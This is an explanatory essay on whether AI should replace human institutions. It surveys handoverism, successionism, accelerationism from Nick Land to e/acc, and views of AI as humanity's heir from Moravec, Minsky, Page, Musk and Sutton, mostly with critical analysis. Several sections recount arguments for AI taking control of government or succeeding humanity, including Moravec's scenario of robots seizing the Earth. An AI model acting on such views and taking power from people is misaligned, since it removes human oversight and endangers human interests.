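# Should AI Replace Human Institutions? Antihumanism, Accelerationism and the Argument from Speciesism

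## What does it mean to say that AI should replace human institutions?

Some writers and technologists hold that artificial intelligence (AI) should take over work that human institutions such as agencies, courts and parliaments now do, and some of them think it should steer the whole future. In "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks why we shouldn't have robot legislators if robot refuse collectors are fine.

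The comparison between collecting refuse and making laws has considerable merit. People want their bins emptied and mostly don't care who or what empties them. They also want sensible laws, and human legislators pass plenty of bad ones. But legislators, unlike refuse collectors, make rules that bind even the people who voted against them, and courts and police enforce those rules. Much of the disagreement about AI in government is over whether that difference still matters once AI is good enough at making laws.

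### The argument in five steps

Without the robots and the bins, the reasoning runs:

1. Human institutions, such as legislatures, courts and agencies, exist to solve problems.
2. What matters about an institution is how well it solves them.
3. The material a decision-maker runs on (its substrate, such as neurons or silicon) makes no difference to how well it decides.
4. AI will solve the problems better than people do.
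5. So AI should make the decisions.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, comes close to defending the whole chain. The blogger argues that, on several plausible views, what matters is how good society's decisions are, not who makes them. Few people object that children can't vote, and nobody thinks researchers need input from people ignorant of cancer before choosing which cancer treatments to develop. Representative democracy already hands decisions from voters to the people they elect. Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI to make better decisions than humans. It should be more virtuous, because designers can aim for good character, which evolution was never aimed at. It should also be smarter and faster, and speed matters because some future threats may leave less time than the fastest human decision takes.

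Before an AI system takes office, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence of alignment, meaning that what the system pursues matches what its makers or the people it affects intend or value. The blogger also wants it to have stable preferences, skill at philosophy, a willingness to revise its values, and a good record on smaller jobs such as running a company. This is not a proposal to put today's models in office. The blogger thinks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is not coherent enough to be president, but suspects its decisions would be better than most presidents' if it were. The claim that AI will do better is therefore a conditional forecast, and a reader can accept the rest of the argument while doubting that the conditions will be met.

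The claim that only results matter seems right for a sewage board but less so for a jury or an election, which people may value partly because they take part in it. Philosophers call the results-only view instrumentalism about democracy, and Bentham's Bulldog calls it plausible without arguing for it at length. The blogger's fallback is that even if taking part has value of its own, the stakes could far outweigh it, but that is a different argument and depends on very large estimates about future minds.

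The point about substrate is the easiest to grant and the least important to the argument. Whether a tax assessment is correct doesn't depend on whether a clerk or a chip produced it. But a minister and a model differ in more than material. The minister lives under the laws the ministry makes, and voters can remove the minister's party from office. Someone who prefers the minister for those reasons isn't objecting to what the model is made of.

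### The vocabulary

In philosophy, antihumanism is the view that the human being is not the source or measure of meaning, value or history. In popular use, it means that humanity deserves no special protection. A scholar can hold the philosophical view and reject the popular one. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and capitalist change rather than restrain it. It doesn't settle who should govern. Many people want AI sooner because they want cures for diseases sooner, and they still expect to elect their governments.

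Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous in *All Animals Are Equal* (Singer 1986), an essay first published in 1974. He compares speciesism to racism. A racist gives extra weight to the interests of his own race when they clash with those of another, and a speciesist lets the interests of his own species override the greater interests of others. Singer extends concern only to sentient beings, by which he means those that can suffer or enjoy things. A boy who kicks a stone along the road does it no wrong, because a stone has no interests.

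Substrate neutrality extends the same idea to machines by holding that a difference in substrate alone makes no moral difference. This principle is easy to confuse with the argument's separate claim about how well machines make decisions. A pocket calculator does sums as reliably as any clerk, but nobody thinks it has interests that should be considered.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status, for example, if there is a reason to spare it pain for its own sake, whatever the effect on its owner. Political authority, by contrast, is a right to make decisions that bind other people.

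### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI should replace human institutions may have in mind any of these:

- AI moral status: AI minds may matter morally for their own sake.
- Delegation: AI should make particular public decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit.
- Handoverism: humans survive and are served best if aligned AI is given control of government or of the future.
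- Successionism: AI should succeed humanity, even at the cost of human interests or survival.

A person can accept that AI systems have moral status and still reject delegating institutional decisions to them. A campaigner who suspects that chatbots can suffer might want laws against mistreating them, yet be horrified to find one deciding disability claims. The capacity to suffer doesn't qualify a chatbot for that job any more than it qualifies a dog. The case for moral status also need not rest on suffering. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems without sentience could in principle count as persons if they had the two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls required of a person: a sense of justice and a conception of the good. But someone could have both capacities and still be bad at deciding disability claims.

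The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that AIs will make some decisions but opposes handing them control. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI executives were attacking a view they ascribed to people at Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replied that of course AIs will hold some such power, and gave the AI coding session he had running as an example. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. Public institutions can also delegate decisions without giving up control. A tax authority, for example, can let software assess returns while parliament keeps the power to switch it off.

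According to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Alexander's essay distinguishes handoverists from successionists because critics tend to lump them together. Successionists would let AI rule even if that meant overriding human interests. Handoverists still put human interests first, and think aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible but does not accept succession, and reports that almost everyone in AI safety opposes it.

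Critics define handoverism differently. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its future to "some sort of all-powerful AI". That definition omits both alignment and the priority of human interests. It sounds like a smear, but it is partly accurate. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring a version in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Human interests would then come first only if those people were right about the alignment.

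At the successionist end, Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", cited by Teslo, describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), citing Daniel Faggella, mentions other successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it.

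The later claims don't always depend on the earlier ones. Alexander's kind of handoverism requires no view about AI moral status, because a ruler with no inner life would be good enough if it looked after people. The lines Teslo quotes from Davis are about what humans are for, and don't depend on whether the AIs that follow would enjoy anything.

### Torres's objection to the word "successionism"

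In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) argues that the word "successionism" does harm because it picks out one faction and hides a larger one. The word has spread through articles such as one by Sigal Samuel in Vox, which described successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. Torres says successionists want to build separate AIs that displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others in Silicon Valley reject that. They want to become the digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers with the help of an aligned superintelligence, but biological humanity could disappear this way too.

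Torres divides the wider programme into two steps, creating or becoming a posthuman species and then letting it replace humanity. People who want only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and people who want both hold the replacement view. Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible, because posthumans would have no use for biological humans who kept consuming resources.

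The distinction between transformed humans and separate AIs is useful, because counting only successionists misses people whose plans also end with no biological humans. Torres is less convincing about who belongs in the wider group. The article's examples include Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres classifies both as "pro-extinctionists", while conceding that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. The classification depends on Torres's own forecast that coexistence would collapse. But someone who wants coexistence doesn't favour extinction, even if they are making a terrible mistake about its prospects.

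| Position | Human survival | Human control | AI interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI moral status alone | Yes | Humans keep it | Count for their own sake |
| Delegation | Yes | Humans keep the final say and can take decisions back | No view needed |
| Handoverism, Alexander's version | Yes, with human interests first | AI has final control | No view needed |
| Handoff to reflective AIs, Bentham's Bulldog's version | Yes | AIs make most high-stakes decisions; under one possible deal humans keep the solar system | Count, and may bring political rights |
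| Successionism | Not required | Ends | AIs inherit the world |
| Becoming digital, as Torres describes it | Biological humans live beside posthumans or die out | Passes to posthumans who were once human | AI is mainly a means |

### Whose interests count, and who may rule

The argument for AI government gets much of its moral force from the comparison with racism, but Singer's principle concerns how much a being's interests count, not whether it should govern. He says that equal consideration can lead to different treatment and different rights. Pigs can't vote, so he considers a pig's right to vote meaningless, but a pig's pain still counts as much as a person's similar pain. Bentham's Bulldog brings up children to show that people tolerate exclusion from the vote, but children also show that a being can have full moral status and no share in government. An institution can also have authority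 without moral status, as when a central bank makes rules that bind every lender in the country, though nobody thinks the bank has feelings.

Being good at decisions doesn't by itself confer authority either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis gives you a reason to believe that you are ill. When a legislature with authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it, even if they correctly judge that 60 would be safe. Most theorists think this duty comes from who made the rule, not from what the rule contains. An AI that works out the ideal speed limit has theoretical authority, but its skill gives it practical authority only if being the best decider entitles it to decide.

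Philosophers use "political authority" in different senses. Some mean only that a government is justified in issuing and enforcing orders. Others mean that its orders create duties, and still others mean that it also has a right to rule, in addition to both of these. An AI that stopped a famine by enforcing rationing might be justified in enforcing it but have no claim on anyone's obedience the following year.

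Thomas Hobbes and David Hume offer the defender some help. Both held that people generally owe obedience to a state that secures enough peace and public benefit, so on their view good results largely justify a state's authority. But a tolerable human government already meets that standard, so a follower of Hume could owe obedience to a mediocre parliament even when an available AI would govern better. Most theorists also require more than benefits, and some hold that nobody may impose duties on a person who hasn't consented.

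Bentham's Bulldog has a better argument for getting from moral status to power. If digital minds received political rights, as excluded humans have in liberal societies, their numbers would eventually let them make nearly all decisions. The blogger cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the figure literally. Singer's example of the pig doesn't answer this argument, because he excludes animals from voting on the grounds that they can't understand it, and an AI with interests and a grasp of politics would pass that test.

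The ballot route still requires someone to decide which AIs may vote. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and for now none should. It also asks whether, if machines do become legal persons, humanity "will still control the pen that draws that circle". Somebody would have to rule on which programs are minds, and on whether a thousand copies of one program get a thousand votes or one. If every copy gets a vote, a company could add voters by renting servers to run more copies.

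## Where do antihumanism and accelerationism come from?

Philosophical antihumanism took its best-known forms in Germany and France between the 1940s and the 1960s. Accelerationism began at an English university in the 1990s, where the philosopher Nick Land combined French theory with computing and free markets. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement for developing AI as fast as possible, began online in 2022. These movements are partly connected, but the philosophers who announced the end of man were arguing about history, knowledge and Marx rather than whether machines should replace people.

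### What the philosophers denied

Martin Heidegger's *Letter on "Humanism"*, published in 1947, attacks the usual definitions of the human being as a rational animal, a person, or a compound of body, soul and spirit. Heidegger doesn't call these definitions false, but he thinks they miss what is distinctive about humans, which is their openness to "being" (roughly, the fact that things exist and can make sense at all). He also thinks philosophy should serve being rather than try to vindicate human culture, so on his view humans are not the measure of everything. But he objects that humanism "does not set the humanitas of the human being high enough", and he denies outright that he is promoting the inhuman, so the letter doesn't endorse replacing humans.

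The French Marxist Louis Althusser opposed the humanism that was spreading among Marxists. The Soviet Union had adopted the slogan "All for Man", and many Marxists were returning to Marx's early writings on alienation. Those writings explain history through a human essence (freedom, reason or community), which people lose to things they have made, such as money and the state, and recover through revolution. In *Marxism and Humanism*, Althusser (1964) argued that Marx abandoned this view in 1845 and from then on explained history through productive forces and the relations between classes, without appealing to a human essence. Althusser called this "theoretical anti-humanism".

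His treatment of Stalin shows what he meant. Communists blamed the Soviet terror on a "cult of personality". Althusser objected that the phrase only describes one man's behaviour, when a Marxist should ask what historical conditions let one man's psychology matter so much. That is a good question whatever one thinks of Marx, and asking it doesn't imply that Stalin's victims were unimportant. Althusser still thought the aim of revolution was to end exploitation. He believed that every society needs ideology and that humanism could be useful as ideology, but he didn't accept it as an explanation.

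In *The Order of Things* (1966), Michel Foucault uses "man" to mean a figure in European knowledge, which he thinks appeared around the end of the eighteenth century along with biology, economics and the historical study of language. Scholars began to treat man as something to study and also as the being whose nature makes study possible. Foucault suspected that newer disciplines such as linguistics and psychoanalysis were dissolving this figure, because they study structures that people follow without being aware of them. If the arrangement collapsed, he wrote, man would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". This is a conditional statement about the human sciences, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of extinction. A page earlier, he describes his remarks on man's disappearance as questions that nobody can yet answer.

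None of the three proposed that machines should rule or replace people. Their arguments weaken one defence of human rule, the claim that humans have a fixed essence which makes them the natural makers of history. Most objections to AI government don't depend on that claim. For example, someone who has lost her disability benefit could agree with Althusser completely and still want a person to hear her appeal.

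### Land's theory of capital

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and led its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students and artists. According to the *New Yorker*'s *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), the group took amphetamines, listened to rave music and looked forward to superintelligent AI, social collapse and human extinction. His prose from this period is difficult to read, but it contains a theory.

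Nick Land's 1993 essay *Machinic Desire* starts from Sigmund Freud's idea that the nervous system acts to get rid of stimulation and return to rest, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. Engineers call this negative feedback. Land was interested in positive feedback, where the output of a process makes the process stronger, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls. He thought capital grows in this way, because profits buy machines that bring in more profits, and it has no resting state to return to.

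Land sees human wants as parts of this circuit. He calls greed an obsolete category and describes a tycoon trying to double ten billion dollars as a "servo-mechanism", a device that keeps a machine on course. This is the background to his most quoted claim in the essay, that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of "its enemy's resources", where the enemy is humanity.

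Land found a precedent in a hypothesis about the origin of life, retold by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this hypothesis, self-copying clay crystals may have built the first components of DNA. Carbon-based molecules then took over more and more of the copying, until they no longer needed the crystals. In Land's version, humans are the crystals. About thirty years later, Ginevra Lily Davis expressed the same idea by describing humans as a "bootloader".

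A year later, Land put the conclusion more bluntly in *Meltdown*, whose most famous line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land describes markets learning to manufacture intelligence, governments panicking and trying to contain it, and man as "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome.

Land also gave this future a timetable. Just before that line he lists the thresholds 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by an ellipsis. Each gap is half the one before it (256 years, then 128, then 64, down to one), so the series converges on 2012. If the essay is a forecast, and people in Silicon Valley now quote it as one, the only part that anyone could check was wrong, though the dates may be decoration in a piece of science fiction.

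By 2014 Land had dropped most of the cyberpunk style and coined a word, teleoplexy, for a process that turns means into ends. People build machines to get things they want. Then competition rewards whoever builds the most productive machines, and productivity becomes the goal. Land holds that this process is indistinguishable from intelligence. A price system already collects scattered information and directs money towards whatever looks most productive. If the most productive investments are machines that improve themselves, including machines that make investment decisions, then the market starts to fund its own improvement. On this account, capital funds artificial intelligence and is itself an early stage of it. Land admits that accelerationists still have to find a way to measure teleoplexy.

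This view is right that competition pushes owners towards the same behaviour whatever they privately want. A factory owner who decides that she has enough money and stops investing will lose business to a rival who keeps investing. But this shows only that no individual controls the process, not that capital does. A process can move in a consistent direction without anything intending it to. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's concept of capital, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that Land follows real tendencies in capitalism, but that contradictions in his theory give reason to doubt capital's supposed break from human subjects.

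Governments haven't behaved quite as he expected either. A hostile CounterPunch article about Land from May 2026 cites a Brookings Institution report that US federal funds committed to AI had risen 966% from 2024, to $7.2 billion, with the Pentagon responsible for nearly all federal purchases. This makes the state look more like a customer of AI than a restraint on it. It hardly proves that the state runs the industry, since Brookings puts projected worldwide AI spending in 2026 at $2.52 trillion.

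Land's theory also doesn't support people who want a benevolent AI to govern. He names a "friendly AI" as one of the things that might abort the whole process, so he would see an aligned system that looked after humans as another obstacle.

### The attack on democracy

Land left academia in 1998 after a breakdown, moved to Shanghai and shifted to the political right. His long online essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) gave a name and some philosophy to neoreaction, a movement of bloggers who wanted to get rid of democracy.

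Much of Land's argument is that democracy uses up the savings and foresight on which civilisation depends. He bases this on a comparison between politicians and kings by the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. An elected politician holds office for a few years, and anything she leaves in the treasury may go to her opponents, so she has a strong reason to spend it now on buying votes. A king who regards the country as his own property has a reason to look after it. Politicians do face this incentive, as pre-election budgets show. But the comparison assumes that kings were careful owners, and many of them bankrupted their countries with wars.

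Land turns to Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, for an alternative. Yarvin would turn the state into a business that owns a country. Shareholders would elect a board, which would hire and fire managers. Residents would be customers, who could leave if they disliked the service but would have no say in how the state is run. His nearest real examples are Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai, where he thinks "political freedom is unimportant by definition when government is stable and effective".

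This is the premise that only results matter, and Yarvin reaches it without AI, since the managers in his scheme are people. The *New Yorker* reports that Land came to favour authoritarian city-states ruled by computers. It's easy to see how he got there, because once residents are customers, it matters much less who or what governs them.

But Yarvin also holds that nobody can limit a sovereign, and that constitutions have only as much authority as the sovereign allows them. If so, customers' right to leave depends entirely on what the owners think is profitable. East Germany built a wall to keep its residents in because it judged that their departure was hurting its economy.

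### How accelerationism got its name, and a left wing

The academic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" to criticize a strand of French theory from after 1968 and what Land had made of it. The *New Yorker* dates the coinage to 2008, while *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, traces it to Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. The passage that best explains the name, which Land quotes, is from 1972. In it, the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further into it, and suggested going further, to "accelerate the process". Noys objected, roughly, that capitalism pushed to its limit may just be a worse capitalism.

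Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the label anyway. Their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) praises Land for seeing how fast capitalism moves, but accuses him of confusing speed with acceleration, which they take to mean movement that people can steer. They argue that capitalism keeps getting faster in directions fixed by profit, and that people get slightly better gadgets out of it. They point out that John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, and that work has instead spread into the rest of life.

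They want to keep the technology and change what it is for. One example they look to is Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to run an economy with computers and economic modelling on what they call a democratic platform. They attribute its failure to the political and technical limits of the time. They are comfortable using models and data, and they blame the 2008 financial crisis on people who gave mathematical models unjustified authority. But they also warn, "Never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us."

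Williams and Srnicek say the goal of democracy is "collective self-mastery", which they explain as people coming to rule themselves. They say that voting and discussion don't define democracy, and they allow secrecy and exclusion a place in politics. A dictator could use these points to defend his rule. But an AI government wouldn't meet their goal, however well it ran the hospitals, because the people under it wouldn't be ruling anything. Their instrumentalism about elections therefore gives no support to AI rule, since self-government is part of the result they want.

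### Effective accelerationism and the argument from physics

The founding document of e/acc is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which the physicist Guillaume Verdon published under the name Beff Jezos with a co-author who goes by Bayeslord. They argue, roughly, that matter that receives a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use more of it. Living things do this, civilisations do it on a larger scale, and intelligence makes both better at it. They conclude that the universe favours the growth of intelligence and energy use, and that people should stop resisting this growth and help it.

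Verdon and Bayeslord also say they have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect that intelligence will have to move to other substrates to spread to the stars. They distrust central control as well. They think markets adapt better than any planner can, and they oppose giving a few regulators or companies authority over AI.

The physics gives them less than they need. They lean on a result in statistical physics that includes Gavin Crooks's fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a small driven process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

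P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(W/kT)

Here W is the work lost as heat, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If W is ten times kT, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as the backward one. This is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other possible futures, so it can't show that a civilisation of machines is more probable than a civilisation of farmers. Some physicists do think that, under particular conditions, matter driven by an outside source of energy can drift towards arrangements that absorb energy well, but those arrangements would include hurricanes.

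Even if the universe does tend towards more intelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone should promote it. The best-established tendency in thermodynamics is that total entropy rises, which on the usual forecast ends with every star burnt out, but nobody thinks we should therefore speed this up. Human bodies tend to fail, and people build hospitals to resist that tendency. An argument that derives a duty from a tendency needs a premise about what is good, which equations don't contain.

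A defender of e/acc could supply the premise that knowledge and conscious experience are good, and that more of them would be better. That is a respectable view, but the moral argument then rests entirely on this premise, and the thermodynamics only helps predict whether the plan will succeed. It is also fair to ask what kind of growth is good, because a planet of automated factories with no conscious beings might use far more energy than a planet of happy people.

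The distrust of planners suggests a better argument. Evolution and markets have produced eyes, languages and cheap food without anyone being in charge, so perhaps people should be slow to overrule such processes. This argument has some force against a regulator who is confident about the future of AI. But such processes don't always deserve deference, since evolution also produced smallpox. Markets have served people well when people were the workers, customers and owners, but that is little evidence of how an economy would work for people if machines filled all three roles.

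Someone with no special loyalty to biology may have nothing against biological people, and Verdon and Bayeslord present their programme as a way of protecting intelligence and consciousness. It would therefore be unfair to read a wish for extinction into any of this. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the most prominent sympathiser, insists in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that humans are and always will be the masters of technology, whereas Land thinks technology is the master of humans.

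The e/acc position also fits badly with the case for AI government. A superintelligence that arranged society for everyone's benefit would be the most centralised authority in history. A consistent follower of Verdon should object to it at least as much as to a powerful regulator.

### Environmental antihumanism

Some people who hope for an end to human dominance reject computers. The critic Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) covers them alongside the technologists. According to The New York Review of Books, Kirsch sees two movements that look like opposites but share the conviction that humanity's reign on Earth is nearly over and that its end is welcome.

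Kirsch calls the environmental side "Anthropocene antihumanism", after the proposed name for a geological age that humans have shaped. Its most extreme figure is the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, who wants people to stop having children so that other species can recover. He also includes David Benatar, who argues that human lives contain more pain than pleasure and that bringing anyone into existence harms them. The technological side includes transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with superintelligent AI and escape the limits of their bodies.

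These thinkers share less than they appear to. MacCormack wants less human growth because it harms other living things, but a machine civilisation that needed ever more energy would harm forests at least as much. Benatar's argument is about suffering, so it would also count against creating AI minds that can suffer. Neither of them has any reason to want a successor to humanity. Kurzweil does want one, but he expects to be part of it.

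Kirsch also includes a very wide range of thinkers. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects to his including philosophers such as Jane Bennett and Graham Harman, who question the line between people and objects but don't want humans to disappear. The reviewer suggests that their work is antihuman only in the way that Buddhism is when it denies a permanent self. The same is true of Heidegger, Althusser and Foucault. Transhumanism is also an awkward fit, because some of its roots are in Renaissance humanism, which praised people who remake themselves.

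### How much of Land reached Silicon Valley?

Andreessen has the strongest link to Land. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* notes that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, and the *New Yorker* reports that he has called Land his favourite philosopher. His manifesto also uses Land's vocabulary when it calls for keeping a "techno-capital" spiral going forever, and the founding text of e/acc borrows Land's term "technocapital singularity".

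There is also evidence of personal contact between Land and people in the AI industry. The *New Yorker* describes a party for Land at a San Francisco mansion, with about a hundred guests. David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted it, and Richard Craib, who runs a hedge fund that trades using AI, paid for Land's flight. Several guests told the reporter that they worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. People in the industry also reported a growing number of reading groups on his work.

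Other supposed links are weaker. Sam Altman once posted "You cannot out-accelerate me", which shows that he knew the slang. The documented influence between Land and the investor Peter Thiel runs from Thiel to Land, whose 2012 essay quotes Thiel's 2009 remark that freedom and democracy are no longer compatible. The essay *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, in the art journal e-flux, casts Thiel as the king of neoreaction, with Yarvin and Land as his knights. Thiel attended a talk by Yarvin in 2020, but that is evidence of an interest in Yarvin rather than in Land. An older profile, Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, connects Land's group with Silicon Valley through a shared taste for speed and disruption, but many people have that taste without having read any philosophy.

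Even Land's admirers may not want what he describes. In the Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê separates Land from the "tech bros" and terrorists who treat accelerationism as a weapon for their own purposes. In Land's theory, people can't use the process for any purpose of their own. According to the *New Yorker*, one guest at the party asked why anyone should have children if humanity is doomed, and the musician Grimes said she felt an urge to make it all stop. Land replied that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful. The *New Yorker* article gives no example of an AI company that changed what it builds because of Land.

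## How did the idea of AI as humanity's heir take hold in Silicon Valley?

Computer scientists described AI as humanity's heir before Nick Land wrote about it. Hans Moravec, from whom Land took the story about clay crystals, directed a robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" would take its place, and he looked forward to it. Some researchers who now welcome AI's takeover still compare the machines to children.

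### Mind children

Moravec's argument starts from two kinds of inheritance. Genes pass on the results of evolution's slow, blind trial and error. Culture passes on what people have learned, through speech, then books, then computers. It changes much faster than genes do, but so far it has depended on human bodies. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book, Moravec expected machines to match human minds eventually. Culture could then continue without biology, and each generation of machines would design a better one. Someone who cares more about human knowledge and projects than about human DNA can see such machines as descendants.

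He estimated the date from the workings of the eye. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each of them. Moravec multiplied the result by 10,000 to get from the retina to the whole brain:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 10,000 = 10 trillion instructions per second

Computing power was getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected supercomputers to reach this level in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. Supercomputers got there in the early 2000s, ahead of his schedule, but without the humanlike intelligence he had expected.

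Moravec didn't want to be left behind by his descendants. He imagined a robot surgeon scanning a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writing a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer, until the skull is empty and her mind is running on a computer. Minds could later copy themselves and swap memories, and eventually people would mostly remember other people's experiences. Brad Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review of Moravec's book, suggested that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct."

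In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander doubts that merging with AI would keep people useful. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects mergers of people and AI to go the same way, and the human part may already be useless by the time anyone can perform the surgery. If he is right, people who welcome AI because they expect to become part of it are likely to be disappointed.

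Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted Moravec's phrase. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." He thought human brains had reached their limits. Experiments suggested that people can learn and later recall no more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would collect about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expected people to replace their brains part by part with something better, so he saw little sense in calling the machines "them".

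Minsky tried these ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. This worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous, but he didn't treat their reaction as a reason to change the plan.

The comparison with children is comforting partly because children don't normally cause their parents' deaths. Parents grow old anyway, and it's good that somebody carries on. But Moravec's robots would displace people who could otherwise have gone on living and having children of their own. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired, Platt pressed Moravec on people who don't want this future. Moravec replied that new robots would be sold on the free market and people could decide whether to buy each one. In his own forecast, though, the human era ends in a way that no buyer has agreed to.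 A company goes bankrupt and leaves its robots unsupervised in space, where they evolve until they want the Earth for themselves. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

### Page, Musk and the bootloader

By 2015 the idea had reached the founders of large companies. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party that year, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms, according to a Business Insider report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark remembered Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. As with e/acc's appeal to physics, calling the step natural doesn't make it desirable. Both reports rely on other people's memories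 of what Page said, so it's hard to know how serious he was.

In August 2014, Elon Musk posted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately looking more probable. Ginevra Lily Davis opens Arena's *The Silicon Man* with that post and a follow-up from April 2025, in which Musk repeated the forecast without saying he hoped it was wrong. Davis uses "boot loader" to describe humanity's role, a term Musk had used in 2014 as a warning.

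On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote approvingly that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and some of the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was talking about a successor species.

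That may read too much into one sentence. Musk didn't say that people should die out, and a real bootloader stays on the computer and runs again at the next start. He has also said that he founded Neuralink, his brain-chip company, to help humanity merge with AI, so he may imagine some version of us continuing with it. But his standard for success leaves out what happens to people, which is far from the position he took in his argument with Page.

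### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has given a much fuller argument than Page's. He won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, for work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. He presented the argument in "AI Succession", a 2023 talk at a conference in Shanghai, and went through it again in 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

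Sutton argues that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whose abilities AI has increased. He starts from the fact that nobody runs the world and people have no agreed plan for it. He says researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He admits that succession could go badly.

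Sutton welcomes AI as humanity's heir because he counts the design of minds as one of four great stages in the history of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and life arose on planets. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, and people can have clever children while knowing very little about intelligence. Now people are starting to design minds, and those minds will design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of this, and he says we can choose whether to regard the AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

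Patel accepted the four steps but wasn't reassured. He said the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. He was also uneasy about how fast AI was gaining power when people don't fully understand it. That lack of understanding is a problem for Sutton's contrast between copying and design, since designers were supposed to understand the minds they design.

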